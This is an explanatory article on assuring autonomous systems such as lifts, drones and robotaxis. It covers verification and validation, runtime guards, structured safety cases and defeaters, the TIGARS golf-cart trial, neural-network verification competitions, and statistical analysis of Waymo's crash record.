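# Assuring autonomous systems beyond verification and validation: argued safety cases, ethical principles and checkable rules

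## Verification, validation and assurance: the background

An autonomous system is a machine that makes operational decisions a person would otherwise make, with little or no human intervention. Driverless taxis, some drones and some care robots are examples. Before such a machine carries passengers or works among people, its makers have to give good grounds for believing it is safe, a task engineers call assurance.

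Assurance for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices rests largely on verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that the system, and therefore its requirements, suit the intended use in the real setting. Civil aviation applies this method very strictly and has an excellent safety record. The method is harder to apply to autonomous systems because their tasks are hard to specify, their learned components are hard to understand, and they operate in open environments. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to supplement it. Some set out a structured argument that a system is safe, and others start from ethical principles and try to make them precise enough to check.

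### A lift controller, from requirement to sign-off

To build the controller of a passenger lift, for example, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm. One hazard is that the car moves off while someone is halfway through the door, so they write a requirement that the car must not leave a landing while a door is open. This requirement covers people, doors and a moving car, but does not yet mention wires or software. The specification comes next and describes the controller's own behaviour. Whenever the door contact reads "open", the controller cuts power to the motor and holds the brake on. A programmer then writes code to do this.

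*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the verification of such a system into three tasks. The first, intent, is to show that the specification ensures that the requirement is met, given certain assumptions about the surroundings. In the lift, one assumption is that the contact reads "open" whenever the door is open. The second, correctness, is to show that the code does what the specification demands. The third, innocuity, is to show that anything in the product that no requirement called for, such as the unused part of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

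Engineers can state correctness as a formula. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* (Goodloe, 2022), a NASA paper, defines a system S as correct if, whenever the starting conditions ψ hold and S runs, S finishes in a state where the required result φ holds. Tests supply much of the evidence for correctness. For the most critical aircraft software, the guideline DO-178C calls for tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, takes every possible outcome. If a lift's code contained the decision "door closed and button pressed", testers applying this rule would have to try it with the door open and closed, and with the button pressed and not pressed.

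A lift can pass verification and still serve its users badly. For example, its doors might begin to close after four seconds when a wheelchair user needs ten, and no requirement covers this. Validation should find such problems, and it requires judgement about the building and the people in it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but they don't claim this for validation.

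Certification is the final step, in which a regulator or independent inspector examines the records and formally accepts the lift for service. Assurance is a broader term. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026: "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A certificate alone does not provide those grounds, because an inspector can issue one on poor grounds.

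### Four assumptions, and how autonomy breaks them

A lift is easy to assure because its engineers can write its requirements in full and understand its critical parts almost completely, they know the conditions in the shaft, and a person can step in when something goes wrong. Each of these assumptions may fail for an autonomous vehicle or robot.

**Complete requirements.** *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) says that most conventional processes assume engineers can fix the requirements completely and precisely before a system goes into operation. It illustrates the difficulty with Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly, without cutting in. A learner driver understands this, but a programmer needs a distance, which depends on speed, weather and what the other driver is about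 to do. People also expect one another to act reasonably in situations that no rule covers, and *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) considers that expectation very difficult to write down as requirements.

Perception poses a deeper problem. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the task. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier of bird photographs. Its developers may have gigabytes of examples but no statement of what makes a picture a picture of a cardinal, so a tester can check the classifier only against more labelled pictures.

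Bloomfield and Rushby hold that strong assurance needs near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them, because testing alone would take too long. Catastrophic failures of an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about even. To support the airliner figure by testing alone, they would need about a billion hours of tests, which is roughly 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

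Prior understanding of a design reduces the testing needed. If close study has made engineers 95% confident that the design contains no faults, a statistical method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them use n hours without failure to predict about 10n more. A new aircraft type might fly 10⁵ hours in its first year, so 10⁴ hours of failure-free tests would be enough to begin, and each year's record would support the prediction for the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this kind of bootstrapping where it rests on tests and experience alone, but accepts it where justified prior confidence comes first. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users bear more risk than later ones, but argue that the early risk is already low enough to tolerate.

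A learned component offers no such advantage. Its behaviour comes from training on data and depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Its developers hope that a network that works on the training examples will work on similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee that. They consider the necessary understanding of these components currently infeasible, and in their June 2025 revision they judge that recent progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons still falls some way short.

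The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona on 18 March 2018 illustrates the problem. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as she walked with a bicycle. The software then classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and "unknown", sometimes switching back and forth, and so never correctly predicted her path. Uber's method of combining sensor data was particularly poor, and developers now use better methods, but nobody yet knows how to assure them.

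A lift works in known conditions, since its shaft changes little from year to year. For road vehicles, engineers define in advance an operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and times of day the driving system is designed for. Leahy and colleagues would like the same approach for robots in people's homes. They also distinguish automation from autonomy by whether the surroundings are controlled. They class a robot on an assembly line as automated, though it may work unattended, because its owners control everything it can meet.

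An ODD narrows the problem but does not list everything that can happen inside it. On an ordinary street in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included pedestrians thrown into a vehicle's path. Surroundings also change after approval, and may contain people who mean harm. For such reasons, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, treats an assurance argument as useful only in the context it was made for.

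Lifts and aircraft both rely on people to deal with problems. When a lift detects a fault, it stops and a technician comes. In aviation, regulators certify the aircraft and license the pilot, who deals with much that the designers did not foresee. A driverless car has no licensed person on board, so some have proposed licensing the machine itself by examination. Goodloe finds this reasonable for documented skills, but a human licence often also depends on a minimum age and years of supervised practice, and nobody understands what these contribute well enough to build it into software.

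Topcu and colleagues count the handover between machine and operator as a possible new source of failure, so keeping a human on call adds a risk. Stopping is not always safe either. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. Software can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but Leahy and colleagues observe that detecting the fault does not settle whether the car should brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether. Somebody has to choose the right fallback beforehand and verify it.

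### Guards around learned components

If engineers cannot understand the learned component well enough, they can try to rely on it less. Bloomfield and Rushby take this approach, which they call the dependability perspective. Engineers surround the learned component with guards, which are simpler components, preferably of conventional design, that check behaviour during operation and step in when a check fails. Each guard contains a runtime monitor, software that compares this behaviour with stated requirements. The safety argument then rests mainly on the guards, because engineers can understand them.

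This design works well for an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, whatever the learned controller does. The design works poorly for a car in traffic, because a guard that checks for collisions has to know where the other road users are, and finding them usually takes machine learning again. Engineers can fall back on a simple emergency-braking system, but collisions ahead are only one hazard among many (one American classification of accidents has 37 categories), and a guard that is too sensitive brakes when there is no danger.

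Two different systems can compensate for some of each other's failures, but no feasible test can establish that they fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in 10,000 demands, both would fail together only once in 100 million. However, some scenes are hard to interpret and may cause both systems to fail at once. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diversity and layered defences, and conclude that these can support moderate assurance.

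They contrast their approach with a "trustworthiness perspective", which relies on careful training, analysis and testing to assure the learned component itself, and they see a spectrum between the two. Their preference has, if anything, hardened. In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and want it to move the other way. Researchers also disagree about how much of conventional practice can be kept. Topcu and colleagues called for a major rethink instead of reusing existing methods, while Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, identify extensions to conventional safety assurance that together may partly close the gaps.

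### The assurance case

Whichever approach engineers take, they need a way to set out why their evidence supports their conclusion. An assurance case does this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context, and when the property is safety engineers call it a safety case. A much reduced one for the lift has three levels:

| Level | Content | Goal Structuring Notation | Claims, arguments and evidence |
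|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The lift is acceptably safe for passengers in this building | Goal | Claim |
| Middle | The car never leaves a landing with a door open; closing doors do not injure anyone; the brake holds a full car | Goals | Sub-claims |
| Bottom | Test records, a proof about the controller's code, brake inspections | Solutions | Evidence |

The last two columns give the terms of the two main notations. Tim Kelly introduced Goal Structuring Notation at the University of York, according to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists its six main elements: goals, solutions, strategies, context, assumptions and justifications. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name. Its arguments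 link each claim to the sub-claims or evidence below it, for instance by dividing the claim into parts or replacing a vague term with a more precise one.

The links between levels need as much care as the boxes. In the lift example, the three sub-claims support the top claim only if they cover every serious hazard. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) gives a similar example for heating-system software. Its top claim, that the system is safe at all times, rests on three sub-claims. Simulation supports the claim about the control function, testing supports the claim about the monitoring function, and formal proof supports the claim that the two functions are independent. Without independence, one fault could disable both the control function and the monitor that should have caught it.

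A reviewer challenges a case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The possibility that a door contact sticks in the "closed" position is a defeater for the lift's first sub-claim, and the engineers must either rule it out or change the design.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 began to replace detailed prescriptions with general goals, and Stroud traces safety cases to the resulting need to show why an activity is safe. Their best-known use is in the offshore oil industry. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, and regulations in 1992 put some of its main recommendations into law, according to an evaluation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Offshore operators must now submit a safety case showing that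 they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable.

The method has known weaknesses. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* points out that a neat diagram in the conventional form of Kelly's notation does not establish that the evidence at the bottom is strong enough. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that assurance can decline into the production of documents, which automated tools may speed up, although the original purpose of a case was to demonstrate and communicate understanding. Autonomous systems add another difficulty. Traditional cases assume that the system and the body of evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) finds all three assumptions under challenge once AI tools help to produce the evidence and the changes come quickly.

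### From principles to checkable requirements

Many of the demands that people make of autonomous systems are too broad to test. For example, two honest engineers could examine the same home robot and the same logs and disagree about whether it meets the demand to "respect the user's privacy". A requirement is checkable if it is precise enough for evidence to show whether a system meets it under stated conditions. "The robot stores no camera images from the bathroom and sends none outside the home" is checkable, because a single stored image from the bathroom would show that the robot had violated it. Goodloe's "actionable specification" is similar but stricter, since it usually means a formal relation between inputs and outputs.

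A precise requirement can miss part of its purpose. A robot could meet the requirement about images and still record conversations in the bathroom, so meeting it does not prove respect for privacy. Learned components have the same problem. Local robustness is one of the few properties that engineers can state exactly for an image classifier N. It requires every image x within a small distance δ of a given image x₀ (‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ) to receive the same label, N(x) = N(x₀). Automated tools can check this for small networks. But a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a post satisfies the formula, and Bloomfield and Rushby object that the goal is accurate perception, which robustness does not ensure.

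Principles enter assurance in different ways, which affect who judges whether a system has met them. An author may put a principle at the top of an assurance case as a claim to argue for, as in a later proposal for robotaxis, and reviewers then judge the argument. Designers may instead derive rules, such as the one about bathroom images, from a principle and check by test or proof that the system follows them. A legislature may also make a principle a legal standard, as the Act of 1974 did when it required work to be safe without specifying how, and regulators and courts then judge whether it has been met. A system can therefore pass its designers' tests without satisfying the law, and a persuasive ethical argument does not show that its software follows any particular rule.

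In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed justifying a system's behaviour directly, instead of relying mainly on compliance with standards or on miles driven, and called this "disruptive assurance". Most later work on robotaxis, aircraft and care robots does not use the label, and much of it uses the older tools of proof, testing and safety cases.

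## The 2019 proposal for disruptive assurance, tried on an experimental road vehicle

The phrase "disruptive assurance" comes from *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019). All four authors worked at Adelard, a London consultancy that also makes software for writing assurance cases. They start with two common ways of defending complex software and find that neither is enough for an autonomous vehicle.

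One approach is to comply with a standard. This works well when the standard sums up long experience with similar products, but validated standards for machine learning and autonomy were lacking in 2019. The other is to "drive to safety", which means running trials until the vehicle's record justifies its release. The distances needed are enormous, as Waymo's record will illustrate. The possibility of attack weakens trial evidence further, because an attacker can wait until the trials are over, and miles driven without an attack do not show how the vehicle would behave under one.

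Bloomfield and colleagues propose starting from the behaviour people want, such as stopping for pedestrians, and arguing directly that the vehicle behaves that way. Compliance records, trial results and analysis of the product can all serve as evidence. Despite the label "disruptive", the nuclear, defence and medical industries already used arguments of this kind. The proposal was new in applying them to machine learning and in using an unfinished case to find out what evidence was missing.

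### Five blocks and a short argument

The notation of claims, arguments and evidence lets authors link claims in almost any way. Adelard's framework limits them to five kinds of step, called blocks, which an earlier study of real safety cases identified. Each block needs a side claim that states why the step is legitimate.

Suppose a team wants to argue that a small self-driving cart is safe around pedestrians on a private test road. With invented figures, the five blocks could build the argument like this:

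| Block | What it does | Step in the argument | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe around pedestrians" becomes "at up to 3 m/s, the cart stops at least 1 m short of anyone standing in its path" | People on this road stand still when the cart approaches |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The cart detects the person at least 5 m away, and then stops within 4 m | The two parts together guarantee the 1 m gap |
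| Calculation or proof | Computes or proves a value | The stopping distance is 3.75 m | The road is dry and level, and the braking figures are right |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one | A copy of the detector on a laboratory computer stands in for the one on the cart | Both have the same software, camera and timing |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties a claim to evidence | A report records that the copy detected the person in all 2,000 filmed approaches | The films represent what the cart will meet |

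The calculation assumes that the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the cart by 2 m/s every second. The cart travels 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 m before it starts to slow and 3² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.25 m while braking.

This argument is most likely to fail in its side claims. The claim about standing still is false if a child runs into the road. The claim about the films is harder to judge, because the report establishes 2,000 successes and the claim covers every future approach. Well-understood physics connects past brake tests to the next stop, but nobody has an equally good theory of a learned detector.

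### What the method found on a golf cart

The authors tried their approach on a golf cart in TIGARS, a British and Japanese project. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) gives the details. The cart controlled its own speed. It found people and vehicles with YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an open-source detection network, and measured distances with a stereo camera and with LiDAR, which uses laser light. The team outlined a safety case from the top-level claims down to the learned component. They then compared the evidence each claim needed with what existing techniques could supply.

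They ran into trouble near the top, because the requirements for trust depended on the vehicle's use, which had not been decided. Developers of such vehicles often begin with a platform for trying out technologies and only gradually work towards a product. A detector for a slow cart on private land needs far less trust than one for a city's transport system, where a single weakness could affect the whole fleet. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that without a stated use nobody can assess the risks or decide how much trust the vehicle needs. A team can work out these requirements as it goes along, but they warn that the resulting design may not scale or may be impossible to deploy.

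Security work was delayed in a similar way. Developers tend to get the functions working first and add protection later, although a vehicle that an attacker can take over is not safe. The authors used PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles, to check whether the development process dealt with security. They thought a mature version of the vehicle might meet the code, but expected industry in general to find it hard. They advised developers to define the stages of a project in advance, consider security at every stage, and apply only part of the code when a prototype cannot yet meet all of it.

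Physical tests exposed other problems, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) describe in the second part of the project's notes. Engineers put the cart on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel printed with a picture of the back of a car. YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture, and labelled some nearby equipment a "fridge". Distance estimates varied from frame to frame, so the cart sometimes registered an object at a safe distance as too close. After a single braking command, the cart had to stop completely before it could speed up again. The LiDAR was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or gave the wrong distance.

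The poor detection, the forced stops and the blind-spot failures had not appeared in the project's simulator. The simulator's timing also varied between runs, so if a result changed after a software update, the engineers could not be sure the update had caused the change. The laboratory tests are weak evidence of how the cart would perform on a road, since the room was small, the engineers had scaled down the distances, and real cars do not have white borders. The tests are better evidence that a simulator can miss faults in how sensors and software work together.

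### Proofs about learned components

A mathematical proof can cover more inputs than any test, but most of the research the TIGARS team reviewed concerned pointwise robustness (the local robustness defined in the previous section), which means that every input within a small distance η of a chosen input receives the same label. Proving this for chosen inputs does not by itself close the gap between the 2,000 filmed approaches and all future ones.

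Such a proof covers a huge number of images but very little of what a camera will see. A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. If every value may change by one step up or down, the neighbourhood holds up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. The next frame from a moving camera will usually still lie outside this neighbourhood, because brightness changes by many steps wherever an object's edge has moved by one pixel. Engineers would then need another proof for that frame, and they cannot list every frame a vehicle's camera will record.

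Bloomfield and colleagues also object that researchers choose the size of η arbitrarily, and that mathematical distance is a poor measure of what people see. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original and look quite different from each other. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also simply cover the sign. They write in the project's notes that they could not find any claim in a vehicle's safety case that pointwise robustness would support. This slightly overstates the case, since a proof can rule out slight sensor noise changing the label of one particular image, but that is a very small part of safe perception.

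They took a more favourable view of proofs about components with a clear specification. Their example was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its neural networks replaced a large look-up table, so the right advice was already known and could be written as constraints. They expected such proofs to suit some route planners too, but not cameras or LiDAR.

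The tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or disprove stated properties of networks. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 contest allowed just under two minutes for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its makers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in the previous year's contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

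The leading tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the outputs of each layer of a network for any input in the chosen region. If the bounds on the final layer exclude every wrong answer, the tool has proved the property. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

Network size is less of an obstacle than it was, since the largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters. But the contest's perception problems were much easier than driving. The YOLO benchmark used a much smaller network than the original YOLO and images of only 52 × 52 pixels. A benchmark for indoor robots allowed the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Six image classifiers trained specifically to be provable also did poorly. The best one labelled 66% of its test images correctly, with proof that the labels would stay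 the same if each brightness value changed by up to about two steps out of 255. For changes of up to eight steps, the best result was about 35%.

Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The organisers want every tool to produce proofs that other software can check in the long term. They still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

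The 2019 distinction between perception and well-specified control has therefore held up better than the complaint about immature tools. In one group of control problems, with two to six inputs, the task was to verify a safety property over all possible states, whereas the image proofs still start from chosen pictures. The later section on pedestrian braking discusses what engineers should require of a learned detector instead.

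### Old tools on the code underneath

A neural network runs on ordinary software that loads its weights, handles images and multiplies matrices. Much of YOLO's software is written in C, which has good tools for static analysis (checking code for faults without running it). The TIGARS team used one of these tools, Polyspace Bug Finder, and found several kinds of potential fault.

Some were memory leaks. The program opened files without closing them or failed to release temporary data, which could cause crashes or corrupt data. It also made many unchecked calls to free, the C function that releases memory, and the authors warned that this might cause the network to load wrong but plausible weights. Possible divisions by zero in the training code could crash a system that continued to learn during operation. Bloomfield and colleagues add that two parts of a webcam demonstration could use the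 same stored image at once. If a vehicle used that code, the detector might miss objects or report some that did not exist.

These warnings concern a general-purpose library, and the team had not yet traced their effects on detection, but they are still a good reason to keep the older methods. A proof about a network's weights no longer applies if a memory fault loads different weights into the car, and retraining cannot repair a faulty loader. Static analysis finds such faults with little effort and needs no theory of what the network has learned. The team knew of no comparable tools for Python, the language of many machine-learning libraries, and suggested that organisations without such tools consider rewriting safety-critical software in a language they can verify.

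All this work concerns whether a vehicle behaves as its makers intend. Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly leave out ethics, advanced safety analysis and the modelling of diverse, layered defences. The TIGARS notes go a little further, recommending that key claims address ethical principles such as those of the European Union's expert group on AI. But their outline case only has a top-level claim that the system "meets key properties", which the notes call vague. This work leaves it to others to turn ethical principles into something precise enough to argue about.

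### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield developed the argument side of the proposal with the computer scientist John Rushby. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call for stricter reasoning than most safety cases contain. Sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them wherever possible, whereas in a typical case they only make it likely. An argument that the cart is safe because the team has dealt with each hazard on a list would also need evidence that the list is complete. If the team has no such evidence, it should add a side claim that marks the gap, so that nobody forgets it.

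Evidence has to pass a stricter test too. It must be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. One measure of this, which the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed, compares the probability of seeing evidence e in the two situations:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose the 2,000 films of the cart come from the same sunny week as the detector's training pictures. A reliable detector might have a 95% chance of passing that test and an unreliable one 85%, so the measure is only about 0.06. If new films taken at dusk and in rain give a reliable detector a 90% chance and an unreliable one 10%, the measure rises to 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to invented probabilities, because the main benefit comes from asking how a bad system would have performed.

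The same habit of mind leads developers to look for defeaters, the reasons for doubt introduced in the previous section. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that all the films came from one sunny week, weakens the support for a claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the cart failing to detect someone. Developers should search for both kinds, record them, and then either refute them or change the system or the argument. Some doubts will remain, which the developers must examine and consciously accept. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no credible remaining doubt would change its conclusion.

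They also suggest calculating confidence in the whole case by multiplying the confidence in its separate claims, if the claims are independent and the reasoning is strict. Twenty claims at 95% confidence each would give only about 36% for the whole. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, knew of little evidence that other methods of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pair examined 12 proposals and got implausible results from every one by altering its authors' examples.

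### Confirmation bias

The developer of a system usually writes its safety case and wants approval for it. Critics fear that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic.

The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 strengthened the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, calling the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case missed the key dangers, and Haddon-Cave warned against "assuming safety" when the purpose was to manage risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult,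 or even impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept this objection as credible, though they reject some other objections to safety cases.

The problem may not be limited to safety cases, since anyone who reviews only evidence that a manufacturer has selected faces a similar risk. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae and Peter Ladkin (2014) discussed Leveson's suggestion that a safety case draws the regulator into the developer's way of thinking. Ladkin asked why, if this bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from it.

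Defeaters are Assurance 2.0's main answer. They help because an explicit list of doubts gives an outside reviewer something to check and makes omissions easier to notice. But someone who believes in the system often chooses the doubts, and can pick ones that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that authors record a reason, the underlying assumptions and the severity for every defeater, including those they dismiss. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias, and offers a classification of known defeaters as a starting point.

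Software can do part of the checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how a reasoning engine called s(CASP) can analyse cases written in Adelard's tool. Such an engine can find a contradiction between two claims, but it cannot discover that YOLO will classify a printed car as a bed, a defeater that came from a physical test.

In two trials, much still depended on the people involved. Adelard wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, and held two workshops where officials and outside experts looked for defeaters. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt in a case, but treat ways to reduce it as outside their study's scope.

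The other trial, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), applied Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. One claim was that monitoring would detect all novel attacks within a day, but its evidence had a defeater. To continue the exercise, the authors openly assumed that the remaining doubt was minor. This was only a demonstration, but a developer under pressure to release a product could make the same assumption. The authors also found that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how strong the evidence must be.

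A more independent check is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team's task is easier than the developer's, since it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended countercases in 2020, but noted that a fully independent team might produce an argument so different from the original that its defeaters would be irrelevant. They left the usefulness of countercases to be tested in practice.

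## Waymo's robotaxis: what hundreds of millions of miles do and do not show

In 2019 "driving to safety" looked hopeless because it required so many miles. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has since driven far enough to test that judgement. Its driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. That distance supports strong claims about injuries on city streets but is still too short to settle much about deaths. It also turned out to be poor evidence that the cars would remain stopped for a school bus.

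### How many miles without a death

Suppose that deaths in a fleet's crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r or more with confidence C, a clean record over n miles must be so unlikely at that rate that its chance is at most 1 − C:

e^(−rn) ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

A commonly used figure for American roads is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109). Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its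 fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover it in about 16 months.

Waymo's total is therefore just short of the 275 million miles, but the formula also applies only to a record without deaths, which Waymo does not have. On 19 January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and killed a 27-year-old man. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the human figure of 1.09 also includes people who die when a speeding driver hits stationary cars, so leaving this death out would bias the comparison. A fatal crash in Dallas in August 2026 came after the period of the data. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, says the robotaxi was not at fault in that crash either.

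Once deaths occur, the calculation has to include the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For one death, with m standing for the expected number rn, the condition becomes e^(−m)(1 + m) ≤ 0.05, which requires m to be at least 4.74. The distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles grows quickly:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
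| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If the San Francisco death were the only one, 271.3 million miles would support the claim with about 79% confidence. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than 40 years at its present pace.

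Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate comparison of deaths. It points instead to a simulation of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about decisions in traffic, but the simulation may have missed faults, as the golf cart's simulator did.

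### The comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same miles say more about them. Waymo publishes these rates for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area combined:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
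| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on a small count. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement. The result has also been stable, with Waymo (2026) reporting reductions of 92% over 170 million miles in March and 94% over 220 million in June.

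The improvement varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure includes crashes in which a human driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires of every operator. The human benchmark uses police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crowded districts have more crashes, Waymo weights the human rate in each district by the share of its own miles driven there. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200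 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with a vehicle outside the fleet after 100 miles has done as well as those two drivers, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate counted crashes.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

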